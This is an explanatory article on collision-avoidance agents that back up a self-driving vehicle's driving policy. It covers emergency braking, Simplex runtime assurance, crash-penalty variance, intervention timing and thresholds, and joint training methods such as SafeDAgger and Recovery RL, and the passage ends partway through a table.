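# Dedicated collision-avoidance agents for autonomous vehicles and how they are trained alongside a driving policy

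## What is a dedicated collision-avoidance agent, and why separate it from the driving policy?

A dedicated collision-avoidance agent is a second decision-maker in a self-driving vehicle, and its only objective is to prevent crashes. It works alongside the driving policy, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed to complete the trip. The agent usually changes nothing, but when a collision threatens, it replaces or corrects the policy's proposed action. Engineers assembled the idea from control theory, software reliability, machine learning and carmakers' practice, rather than from a single founding paper.

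A left turn across oncoming traffic illustrates the arrangement. The vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) and is 15 metres from the point where its path crosses that of an oncoming car. The car seemed to be slowing, so the driving policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² and clear the junction. But the car then holds a steady 14 metres per second, 22 metres from the crossing point, so both vehicles would get there in just under 1.6 seconds. The collision-avoidance agent proposes to brake at 4 m/s² instead. The vehicle does so and stops in 8 metres, 7 metres short of the crossing point. If it had begun braking at that rate one second later, it would not have stopped in time.

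Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022) simulated this manoeuvre in *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, where the vehicle cannot tell beforehand whether an oncoming driver will give way or speed through. In their system, as in any such design, the driving policy and its backup each use sensor data to propose an action. An arbiter, which is a rule or module, chooses one proposal, and the vehicle's brakes, motor and steering carry it out. Their arbiter simulates each policy under many guesses about the other drivers and gives control to the policy with the smallest share of runs ending in a collision. Simpler arbiters compare a measurement, such as the seconds left before contact, with a threshold.

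An intervention is any moment when the agent replaces or changes the driving policy's proposal. It is a false intervention if the driving policy would have stayed safe anyway. A missed intervention is a collision course on which the agent acted too late or not at all. Engineers have to track both errors, because an agent that brakes hard at the slightest sign of danger would miss very few collision courses but make the car too unpleasant to ride in.

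### How a policy learns from reward

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each time step the learner observes a situation *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a numerical reward *r*. The situation then changes, partly because of the action and partly because of other road users. A policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters so that it collects more reward. A policy is frozen once engineers stop adjusting its parameters.

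In the left-turn simulation, the policy chooses among six accelerations, from −4 to +2 m/s². It loses 0.1 points every time step and 5 points for a collision. These penalties favor crossing quickly without a collision, but when summed without discounting, they also rank an early crash above a long wait. A driver who waits 60 steps for a gap loses 6 points, while one who crashes on the fifth step loses 5.4 if the crash ends the episode. The main argument for a separate agent starts from the difficulty of setting the collision penalty.

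Learners usually do not add rewards up plainly. They maximise the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash 25 seconds away counts for about 8% of its full penalty. Discounting makes learning more tractable, at the price of some short-sightedness.

Two families of algorithm recur in this field. The first learns an action-value function Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the value of the best next action. It can learn from stored experience as well as new experience, which matters when dangerous experience is scarce. The second family, policy gradient methods, runs whole episodes and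 makes the actions taken in them more or less probable according to the return.

A safety critic is an action-value function used only to estimate the risk of collision. If a crash counts as 1 and everything else as 0, with no discounting, Q(s, a) is the probability that a collision follows from taking action a in state s. A collision-avoidance agent can use this estimate to decide when to act and what to do.

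### Two ancestors: emergency braking and Simplex

Millions of human drivers already have a backup of this kind, called automatic emergency braking (AEB). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made it compulsory for new light vehicles in 2024. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, when a crash appears imminent, AEB applies the brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. Research programmes on AEB began in the 1990s, and NHTSA cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that it cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50%.

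Even a backup that can only brake may do so when it shouldn't. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 trade-press report, describes an open federal investigation into Freightliner trucks that followed 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. Carmakers have a related complaint about the 2024 rule, which demands more of AEB than most existing systems deliver. Their trade association says it would make driving "unpredictable and erratic", according to the Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. NHTSA has since proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator said this was because the technology had progressed less than expected, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech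 in New Cars*.

The other ancestor, the Simplex architecture, backs up a machine. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting routine that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast routine runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but never add, alter or delete one. If it finishes on time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the program uses its result. Otherwise the slow routine sorts the list. The result is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast routine contains, and usually fast.

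No such check is possible for a vehicle, because nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct at the moment it is given. Sha uses a weaker test, which is whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety after the command. If it could, the complex controller's command is allowed. The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, its secondary controller is based on the 747's, and the aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

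In driving, the weaker question corresponds to a policy's feasible set, the situations from which that policy, left alone, never crashes. In the left turn, the vehicle 15 metres from the crossing point was still inside the feasible set of a policy that brakes at 4 m/s², but it would have left the set a second later. A Simplex arbiter keeps the vehicle inside the region of the backup's feasible set that engineers have certified. If that region is small, the complex controller can operate only in a narrow range of situations. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) aims to ease this limitation by recomputing the region for the current context.

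Engineers call the wider practice runtime assurance, which means monitoring a complex, untrusted controller while it runs and switching to a trusted one when needed. This limits what the untrusted controller can do but does not verify it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point for learned controllers in particular.

Classic Simplex requires a provably safe backup controller, which seems to rule out a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each of the backup's plans instead of proving the backup itself safe. At every time step, the backup takes the main controller's next command and tries to extend it into a plan that ends in a permanently safe state, which for a car could be stopped at the side of the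 road. A checking module tests the plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the module stores it and executes its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command of the last plan that passed. Neither controller has to be reliable, but the model does, and the system must start with a safe plan already stored.

A learned backup can brake, swerve or speed up as the situation requires, and it can change its manoeuvre partway through when another driver reacts. Earlier systems are more limited. AEB only brakes, and the automatic ground-collision system on aircraft, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. Lecerf and colleagues point out that a backup that follows a fixed sequence ignores other drivers' reactions and may fail because of them.

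But a learned agent is competent only in situations like those it has trained on, and it takes over in situations that the driving policy's own actions have created. Lecerf and colleagues ran into this problem, so they started half of the backup's training episodes from situations that their driving policy had visited. Another problem, which AEB and classic Simplex don't have, arises if the driving policy keeps learning while the agent protects it. The policy's driving may come to depend on the agent, which would then face different emergencies from those it trained on.

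### Why average reward copes badly with rare crashes

A developer might want two decision-makers because even a well-designed driving policy may not learn to avoid crashes the way human drivers do. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives the best-developed reason for this doubt.

In one example, a car is learning to overtake. An attempt without a crash earns a reward between −1 and 1, high for a smooth overtake and low for staying stuck behind a slow vehicle. A crash earns −r. If crashes happen with probability *p*, they contribute −*pr* to the average reward, and the question is how large *r* has to be.

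Suppose the crash probability *p* is one in a million and the crash penalty *r* is 1,000 points. Crashes then reduce the score by an average of 0.001 points per attempt. If a reckless policy that crashes at this rate also completes two more overtakes per thousand attempts than a policy that never crashes, at one point each, it gains 0.002 points per attempt and loses 0.001, so training will favour it. For crashes to weigh as much as the overtake itself, *pr* has to be about 1, so *r* must be about 1/*p*, or one million points. The paper argues for a much larger *r* still, to be sure of keeping crashes that rare.

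The trouble comes with the variance, the measure of how widely returns scatter around their average. Nearly every attempt now returns something between −1 and 1, and one in a million returns −1,000,000. The paper's lemma gives a lower bound on the variance of the return:

Var ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

With p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10⁶, the first term is 1,000,000 and the second is just under 4. The variance is therefore at least about 999,996, or roughly 1/p. The standard deviation is about 1,000, although the quantity's ordinary range is only two points wide. Raising the penalty to ten million, in line with the wide margin the authors call for, increases the variance a hundredfold.

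With a standard deviation of 1,000, a learner needs about 100 million attempts to estimate its average return with a standard error of 0.1. At 25 seconds each, the length of an episode in the paper's merging experiment, that is 79 years of driving. A large bank of simulators could run that many attempts, but they would produce only one estimate for one policy, and the policy changes with every update. The learner also has to find the crashes, and after a million attempts it still has a 37% chance of not having seen any. The paper considers a crash probability of one in a billion, which would require a thousand times as many attempts for both tasks. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each return so that only deviations from the expected return count, but the paper expects little benefit here because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

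The arithmetic is correct, but it does not by itself justify a second learned agent, because crashes are just as rare when the crash penalty moves to a separate learner. If a crash scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the variance falls to about one millionth, but estimating a one-in-a-million crash rate to within 10% still takes about 100 million episodes. Separation does allow each learner to train on different experience. If all of the collision-avoidance agent's episodes begin moments before a possible collision, and one in ten ends in a crash, about 900 episodes give the same 10% precision. A driving policy trained on such episodes would get a badly distorted picture of ordinary traffic unless its trainers corrected for the imbalance.

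Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead concluded from their argument that safety should not be learned at all. They split the policy in two. The learned part outputs "Desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for every nearby vehicle that says whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A conventional planner with no learned components turns these Desires into a cost function and searches for the trajectory that minimizes it over the next second. The planner considers only trajectories that stay on the roadway and don't come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. These constraints are hard, so bad Desires can make the drive awkward but can't override them.

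The safety that the constraints provide depends on the predictions they use. If another driver does something unforeseen, a trajectory that satisfied every constraint can still end in a crash, and in some situations no trajectory may satisfy them all. The researchers tested the scheme on a double merge, where vehicles from both sides must cross into each other's lanes, and trained it against copies of itself. They used proprietary software and call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. They report no crash rates, so their argument about variance is better supported than their proposed solution.

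### The case for a single policy

A single policy can instead be trained to maximise the reward from the trip while keeping the crash probability below some limit δ. The usual method subtracts λ × (crash probability − δ) from the reward and raises the multiplier λ for as long as the policy exceeds the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty. The variance argument still applies, because λ is a crash penalty and the learner still has to measure how often it crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also considered a method that optimises the reward first and then shifts the solution to satisfy the constraints. They rejected it for driving because it needs constraints that are linear in the policy's parameters, which they are not in a deep network.

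Still, a single policy has advantages. Two decision-makers can disagree about whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, and an arbiter then has to choose between them in a fraction of a second. A single policy can also slow down early when it predicts a hazard, whereas in a pair the driving policy may approach the hazard too fast and leave the collision-avoidance agent to brake hard. A single policy also avoids passing control back and forth. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters, which continuously adjust a controller's commands, can introduce chattering, a rapid flicker between corrections.

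An agent that checks only for collisions also misses other problems that can make a trip fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested this by planting faults in a simulated route planner, so that it skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its travel budget. The vehicle completed 44% of its missions with no monitor. It also completed 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, which detected none of the planted faults. With a monitor that also checked mission progress, it completed 73%. Another collision-avoidance method intervened about 50 times per run and completed 40% of missions, which was no better than having no monitor, given the margin of error. The comparison is a little unfair to the collision-only design, which was not built to catch such faults, and it rests on 108 simulated runs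 per method, but it does show the limits of such an agent.

Mehmood and colleagues justify separation on engineering rather than statistical grounds. They kept their two controllers separate, even though neither was verified, so that one could be dedicated to progress and the other to safe fallback plans. They concede that safety alone is trivial, because a checking module that rejects every new plan is perfectly safe. They therefore also ask for what they call transparency, meaning that the main controller should keep control as long as it behaves well. By that standard, a separate agent needs to have few false interventions as well as few crashes.

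Experiments could settle most of this. A fair experiment would give both designs the same sensors, driving experience and total network size, so that the pair has no advantage from being bigger. It would use closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle's actions change what happens next, because a recording cannot show how other drivers would respond to sudden braking. It would also compare crashes at equal trip times, since either design can avoid crashes by driving very slowly. If the single policy matched the pair in situations that neither had trained on, the main remaining reason for a second agent would be practical: engineers can inspect and test a small component more thoroughly than a large one. Recovery RL, which trains a task policy together with a separate protective one, compared the pair with single-policy methods, but on robot tasks rather than in traffic. Some vehicles on public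 roads already have a separate safety layer, but their records cannot show which design is safer until both have been run on comparable routes. That comparison would require a lot of driving, because at one crash per million manoeuvres, ten million manoeuvres would yield about ten crashes for each design, too few to distinguish a 20% improvement from chance.

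## When should the agent take over, and what can it still do?

A collision-avoidance agent that acts early will sometimes brake for a danger that would have passed anyway (a false intervention). If it waits until the danger is certain, the vehicle may be too close to stop or steer clear. How long it can safely wait depends on the speed, the road surface and the manoeuvre.

### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

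Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, call that rate a common estimate of a passenger car's maximum braking on a dry road. If braking starts 0.2 seconds after the agent's decision, the vehicle covers 2.78 metres before it begins to slow, then needs v²/(2 × 8), or 12.06 metres, to stop. The agent therefore has to act at least 14.8 metres from the obstacle, or 19 metres if the delay is 0.5 seconds.

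The vehicle could also swerve. If it has to move 1.5 metres sideways to clear the obstacle and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², the shift takes √(2 × 1.5/5), or 0.77 seconds. Adding the 0.2-second delay gives 0.97 seconds, during which the vehicle covers 13.5 metres at 50 km/h and 27 metres at 100 km/h, half the 54 metres it needs to stop from 100 km/h.

The time needed to stop grows with speed, while the time needed to move sideways doesn't. Measured in seconds before contact, the last moment to brake is the delay plus v/(2 × 8), and the last moment to steer is always 0.97 seconds. At 50 km/h, the two are only a tenth of a second apart. At 100 km/h, steering still works for almost a second after it is too late to stop. Below about 45 km/h, braking stays available longer than steering.

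This calculation assumes that the vehicle reaches full acceleration at once and holds it. It also ends with the vehicle still moving sideways at 3.9 m/s. To straighten out afterwards, the vehicle needs another 1.5 metres of free road to the side. If it doesn't have that room, it has to start countersteering halfway through, and the manoeuvre takes longer:

| Manoeuvre, with 0.2 s delay | From 50 km/h | From 100 km/h |
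|---|---|---|
| Stop | 14.8 m (1.07 s before contact) | 53.8 m (1.94 s) |
| Move 1.5 m sideways | 13.5 m (0.97 s) | 27.1 m (0.97 s) |
| Move 1.5 m sideways and straighten | 18.0 m (1.30 s) | 36.0 m (1.30 s) |

With the countersteer included, swerving loses its small advantage at 50 km/h but keeps a large one at 100 km/h. Real steering also responds with a lag. In the vehicle tests in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022), braking the wheels on one side harder helped compensate for this lag. The controller also needed extra steering at the end to stabilise the car in the next lane.

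*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) reports that human drivers are more likely to brake than to steer, even though steering, alone or combined with braking, avoids obstacles better. Some automated designs also prioritize braking. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes one that steers only once braking can no longer prevent the collision. This keeps the vehicle in its lane whenever possible, since a swerve may lead into oncoming traffic.

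In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a truck blocking a T-junction, with approach speeds from 30 to 72 km/h. Across 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a high-grip road, emergency braking alone avoided the truck in 45% of cases, and strategies that could also steer avoided it in 81%. When the time to collision was 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy succeeded in more than 27% of cases. On a very slippery road with one second to collision, no strategy avoided the truck at any speed.

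Braking alone never succeeded above about 56 km/h, which is surprisingly low. A vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop from 72 km/h if the agent acts 1.5 seconds before contact, and the simulations included times of up to 2.95 seconds. The simulation may have given fast vehicles too short an approach or too weak a brake, so steering's advantage over braking could be smaller in other conditions.

### What it costs to act early or late

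Within the time available, engineers can still choose how early the agent acts. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, measured the effect of this choice in a simulation of small race cars. Their driving policy had learned on tracks with gentle corners, and they tested it on tracks with sharp ones. Without a collision-avoidance agent, it crashed in 45 of 60 laps. The agent prevented every crash whether it acted early or late, but laps took 31.4 seconds with the early setting and 30.4 seconds with the late one.

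On a slippery track, with the agent's model of the car left unchanged, the car now crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the late setting and still had no crashes with the early one. So acting early leaves a margin for error in case the agent's model is wrong, though it wastes some time if the model is right.

Borquez and Fisac also tried varying the setting during the lap, so that the agent acted earlier when the driving policy's sensor readings looked unfamiliar. This version never crashed on either surface, and on the slippery one it was half a second per lap faster than the early setting. But it could not sense the loss of grip. It worked because the corners where grip mattered most were also the unfamiliar ones, which might not be true on a public road. Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary.

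A driving policy can also fail when it has plenty of time to brake. Theodoridis and colleagues edited pedestrians and stationary cars into the vehicle's path in real driving scenes and recorded how six recent driving models changed their plans. The vehicles were travelling at 40 km/h or less, so deciding to brake 0.9 seconds before contact would have left enough time to stop, even with a 0.2-second delay. In the best result, with a pedestrian two seconds ahead, the model's plan was still unsafe in 62% of cases. The test scored only one plan per scene, so it did not count any braking that a later plan might have added.

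Two of the six models write out their reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian was in the path, they usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but in most cases the braking in the planned trajectory wasn't hard enough. A collision-avoidance agent should therefore judge the trajectory rather than any explanation that comes with it.

### Using a distance rule as the trigger

One way to decide when to intervene is to compare the gap ahead with a minimum safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived such a distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that formalises what careful driving requires. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum distance is

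d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the most that the rear car might accelerate during it. After that, the rear car brakes at b_min or harder. The front car may brake at up to b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance that the front car covers.

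If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the formula gives

d = 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1 = 22.8 metres

RSS defines the situation as dangerous when the gap falls below this distance. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake at b_min or harder for as long as the danger lasts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The rule therefore keeps the vehicle inside the feasible set of a policy that brakes at b_min.

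The distance depends heavily on the chosen values. If engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 8 m/s² rather than 4, the distance shrinks to 9 metres, but every intervention may then require an emergency stop. If they instead assume that the front car could stop instantly, the distance grows to 34.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because cautious assumptions cover more emergencies but can make normal traffic impossible. With the original values, a car following one second behind another at 50 km/h would be too close, even if the driver in front did not intend to brake.

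### Using a safety critic as the trigger

A distance rule of this kind considers only where the cars are and how fast they are moving. A safety critic also considers the proposed action, so at the same distance it can accept a command to brake and reject one to accelerate. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the critic for robots by the equation

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

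where *s* is the current situation and *a* is now the proposed action. The value of *c* is 1 if the situation is already a collision and 0 if it isn't. The next situation is s′, the action taken there is a′, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. As before, γ is the discount factor. In a collision, the second term disappears and Q equals 1. Otherwise, the risk now is the average risk one step later, multiplied by γ. The critic learns these values from recorded experience, and the agent takes over when Q(s, a) exceeds a threshold ε.

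With γ = 1, Q is the probability of a collision. A smaller γ makes the agent act later, because a collision certain to happen in *n* steps scores only γⁿ. With ten decisions a second and a threshold of 0.1, the agent reacts to such a collision about 1 second ahead if γ = 0.8, and about 4.5 seconds ahead if γ = 0.95. One second is too little time to stop from 100 km/h and barely enough to swerve. But with γ = 0.95, the agent also reacts to a 20% chance of a collision one second away. If that 20% is the chance of a collision with the driving policy left in control, four in five of those interventions will be unnecessary.

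The estimate also depends on who drives after the proposed action. If the driving policy keeps driving, Q shows whether the agent needs to intervene. If the agent takes over, Q shows whether it could still prevent a collision one step later, which is the test Sha proposed for Simplex. Thananjeyan and colleagues estimate the risk for the policy and agent together, with the agent taking over whenever the estimated risk exceeds the threshold.

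Engineers can also use a model of the vehicle, instead of a learned critic, to test whether a rescue is possible. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares two such methods. Model predictive shielding checks a single plan, in which the driving policy acts for one more step and then the backup takes over. Gatekeeper also checks plans in which the backup takes over later, so it accepts every proposal that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes others. For example, if a vehicle is halfway across an oncoming lane, braking at the next step could leave it stopped in the path of traffic. Continuing for another second and then braking might be safe, but only gatekeeper would check that plan.

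### Replacing, correcting or vetoing an action

The agent can replace the driving policy's action with its own, adjust that action only as much as safety requires, or veto it so that the policy has to propose another.

Thananjeyan and colleagues use replacement, as do AEB and classic Simplex. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that replacement can in principle interfere least, because the agent can wait until the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe region. But the agent may then have to brake or steer abruptly.

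An agent that corrects actions searches at every step for the command closest to the driving policy's that still meets a safety condition. Suppose the condition concerns the margin *h*, which is the distance that would remain in front of an obstacle if the vehicle braked at 8 m/s² from now on. The agent might allow this margin to shrink by at most its own size per second, so that a margin of 10 metres may shrink at 10 metres per second. For a vehicle with speed *v* and acceleration *a*, this means

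v(1 + a/8) ≤ h

At 50 km/h and 27 metres from a stationary obstacle, *h* is about 15 metres. If the driving policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the agent reduces this to 0.6 m/s². If the vehicle were still travelling at 50 km/h at 22 metres, the agent would require it to brake at 2.2 m/s², and at 17 metres at 5.1 m/s². With replacement, the agent could do nothing until 12 metres and would then have to brake at the full 8 m/s². (These figures leave out the delay.)

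Correction is gentler, but it affects more of the drive, including moments when the driving policy would have slowed down by itself. Borquez and Fisac's agent, which works this way, let the car lose at most 8% of its margin per step in its early setting and 55% in its late setting. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most existing agents, including those that correct, leave a command unchanged unless it fails the safety check.

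A veto leaves more of the decision to the driving policy, which has information about where the vehicle is going. If the agent rejects an acceleration, for example, the policy might change lanes rather than brake. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with Safety Q-Functions for RL (SQRL), which vetoes any action whose estimated risk is above the threshold. Their method achieved more successes per collision or other violation. But SQRL also trains its policy differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether replacement is better than a veto.

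Vetoing unsafe actions does not help if the driving policy proposes no safe ones. Theodoridis and colleagues created 300 scenes with an obstacle in the path and had one driving model generate a group of 32 trajectories for each. Further training would have reinforced a safe trajectory in only 1.3% of these groups, which suggests that the model rarely produced one. An agent that vetoes actions therefore needs its own fallback manoeuvre and a limit on how long it waits for the driving policy to propose a safe action.

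### Returning control

Thananjeyan and colleagues use the same threshold for taking control and for returning it. In traffic, this could make the vehicle alternate rapidly between braking and accelerating. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the driving policy proposes accelerating towards a slower car, with a risk of 0.11. The agent brakes. A tenth of a second later, the same proposal has a risk of 0.09, so the driving policy regains control and accelerates, which pushes the risk back above 0.10. Wang and colleagues warn that switching can produce this kind of chatter when a controller repeatedly pushes towards the edge of the safe region.

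A lower risk threshold for returning control prevents this. If the agent takes over when the risk rises above 0.10 and gives control back only when it falls below 0.03, it has to create some distance first. With a distance rule, it could take over at 22.8 metres and give control back at 28. But if the risk threshold for returning control is too low, the risk in dense traffic might never fall that far, and the agent, which isn't trained to complete the trip, would keep control.

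The agent also has to assess what the driving policy would do next, rather than how safe the vehicle is at the moment. The vehicle may be safe only because the agent is braking. If the driving policy still proposes to accelerate into the same gap, the agent should keep control.

Timing also matters during a swerve. After the 1.5-metre shift at 100 km/h, the vehicle points about 8 degrees away from its original direction. The obstacle is no longer straight ahead, so the estimated risk may already be low, but the driving policy may never have had to recover from such a position. The hazards Arab and colleagues list in their analysis of the T-junction include ending a manoeuvre before the vehicle has cleared the obstacle and continuing it into an unsafe lane.

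### When the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision

Sometimes no manoeuvre will work, for instance because a pedestrian has stepped out from behind a parked van. The agent can then only try to reduce the harm. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained an early agent for this purpose. They used an existing estimate, based on German accident data, of the probability that a pedestrian dies when a car hits them at *v* km/h:

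P = 1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

At 50 km/h the probability is 8.3%. If the vehicle in the stopping example is only 10 metres from the pedestrian when the agent decides to brake, it can't stop in time but slows to 32 km/h before impact, which lowers the probability to 1.7%. With a delay of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, it hits the pedestrian at 43 km/h, and the probability is 4.7%.

Porav and Newman's agent controlled steering and braking in a driving simulator, in scenes that began between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds before a collision. They trained two versions by reinforcement learning. One lost a point for every person involved in a collision. The other lost points according to the estimated risk of injury, using the formula above for pedestrians and a similar one for people in cars.

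At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and half a second before contact, a pedestrian's probability of severe injury was 5.4% with straight-line braking alone, 2.5% with the version that counted people and 1.1% with the version that estimated injuries. At 30 m/s, the version that counted people did better than the one that estimated injuries, with 2.9% against 3.5%. But it sometimes put people in cars in more danger than braking alone did. At 20 m/s and 0.75 seconds before contact, their probability of severe injury was 0.75% with that version, 0.60% with braking alone and 0.12% with the version that estimated injuries.

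These results come entirely from simulation, and the other road users in it couldn't brake or turn away. The simulator also gave the agent images with every pedestrian and vehicle already labelled. On a real road, the agent would have to recognise them first, which takes time and can go wrong.

The safety critic defined above would work poorly in these situations because it gives every collision the same value, *c* = 1. When a collision is certain, Q varies only with its timing, because γ makes later collisions count for less. An agent that minimises Q might therefore delay the impact instead of softening it. One remedy is to replace *c* with a measure of severity.

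Such a measure needs to include more than speed. When the front of one vehicle hits the side of another, injuries depend mainly on the impact speed, the point of impact and whether the other vehicle is a car or a bicycle, according to *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025). *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) represents each vehicle as three circles and gives each of the nine possible pairings its own severity, so an impact at the driver's door can be rated as more severe than one at the bumper.

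It is unclear how often an agent would face such a choice. Arab and colleagues classified only 1.9% of their T-junction cases as ones where the vehicle could no longer avoid the truck but could still reduce the damage. Yet they also report that the steering strategies reduced the severity in 91% of cases and avoided the collision in 81%, which implies that such cases made up about 10%. Both estimates come from a single junction with a single truck. With several people nearby, the agent might also have to choose whom to put at risk, and Porav and Newman decline to say what it should do.

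## Can the agent and the driving policy be trained together?

Training a collision-avoidance agent and its driving policy together lets each adapt to the other, but each must also learn while the other keeps changing.

### SafeDAgger

An early driving system of this kind used imitation instead of reward. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a neural network to steer and brake from front-camera images by copying a reference driver. A well-known weakness of copying is that small errors carry the car into positions the reference driver never reached, where the network has no example to follow. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, lets the network drive and asks the reference driver for the right action in every situation that comes up, which is a lot of work if the reference driver is a person.

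SafeDAgger adds a second network, the safety policy, which predicts when the driving policy's steering will differ too much from the reference driver's. When the safety policy flags a situation, the reference driver takes over. The safety policy should flag any difference above 0.05 (a squared difference of 0.0025), which is 2.5% of the full steering range of −1 to 1. At the start, about 22% of the training examples were over this limit.

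Zhang and Cho retrained the two networks in alternation:

1. They trained the driving policy on examples from the reference driver, and the safety policy on the driving policy's errors.
2. They let the driving policy drive, with the reference driver taking over in flagged situations.
3. They added only the flagged situations to the training examples, together with the reference driver's actions, and retrained the driving policy.
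4. They retrained the safety policy to predict the new driving policy's errors, then went back to step 2.

SafeDAgger's training ran for three rounds in a racing simulator, and the tests used three tracks that neither the driving policy nor the safety policy had seen. Even before the first round, the driving policy drove without fault when the safety policy could call in the reference driver, who drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After the third round, the driving policy could drive without help. It also improved much faster than a policy trained by ordinary DAgger on the same number of examples, probably because SafeDAgger's examples were the difficult ones.

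But neither network had learned to avoid collisions. The safety policy only decides when to hand control to a hand-written controller, which read the other cars' positions directly from the simulator. It also predicts only whether the driving policy's steering will differ from the controller's, not whether the car is in danger. If the driving policy failed to brake for a stopped car, the steering difference might be zero. Zhang and Cho suggest extending the safety policy to evaluate an action as well as a situation, which would make it similar to an action-value function and might let it choose actions itself.

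### Recovery RL, step by step

Recovery RL has such a function, called a safety critic, and a learned agent that acts on its output. Thananjeyan and colleagues designed Recovery RL for robots, so it has a task policy in place of the driving policy. The task policy might, for example, move a gripper towards a block.

The researchers trained the critic and the agent on recordings that included failures before the task policy took its first action. For the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the gripper tasks, they guided the gripper to the blocks and added random noise to its controls so that it sometimes knocked one over. Each task had 6,000 to 20,000 recorded time steps, of which 2% to 17% contained a violation, meaning a collision or another forbidden event.

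The task policy then starts to learn by trial and error, and the agent replaces any action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. The result of each step goes into two stores of experience, called replay buffers. The task policy learns from one, and the critic and agent learn from the other, which already holds the examples of failure.

Suppose the method is controlling a car that is travelling at 14 m/s behind a slower one, with ten decisions a second. The driving policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The critic estimates the risk at 0.4, and the threshold is 0.3, so the agent brakes at 4 m/s² instead. A tenth of a second later, the car has covered 1.38 metres and slowed to 13.6 m/s. If the reward is the distance covered, the buffers receive these records:

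| | Driving policy's buffer | Agent's buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 14 m/s, slower car ahead | 14 m/s, slower car ahead |
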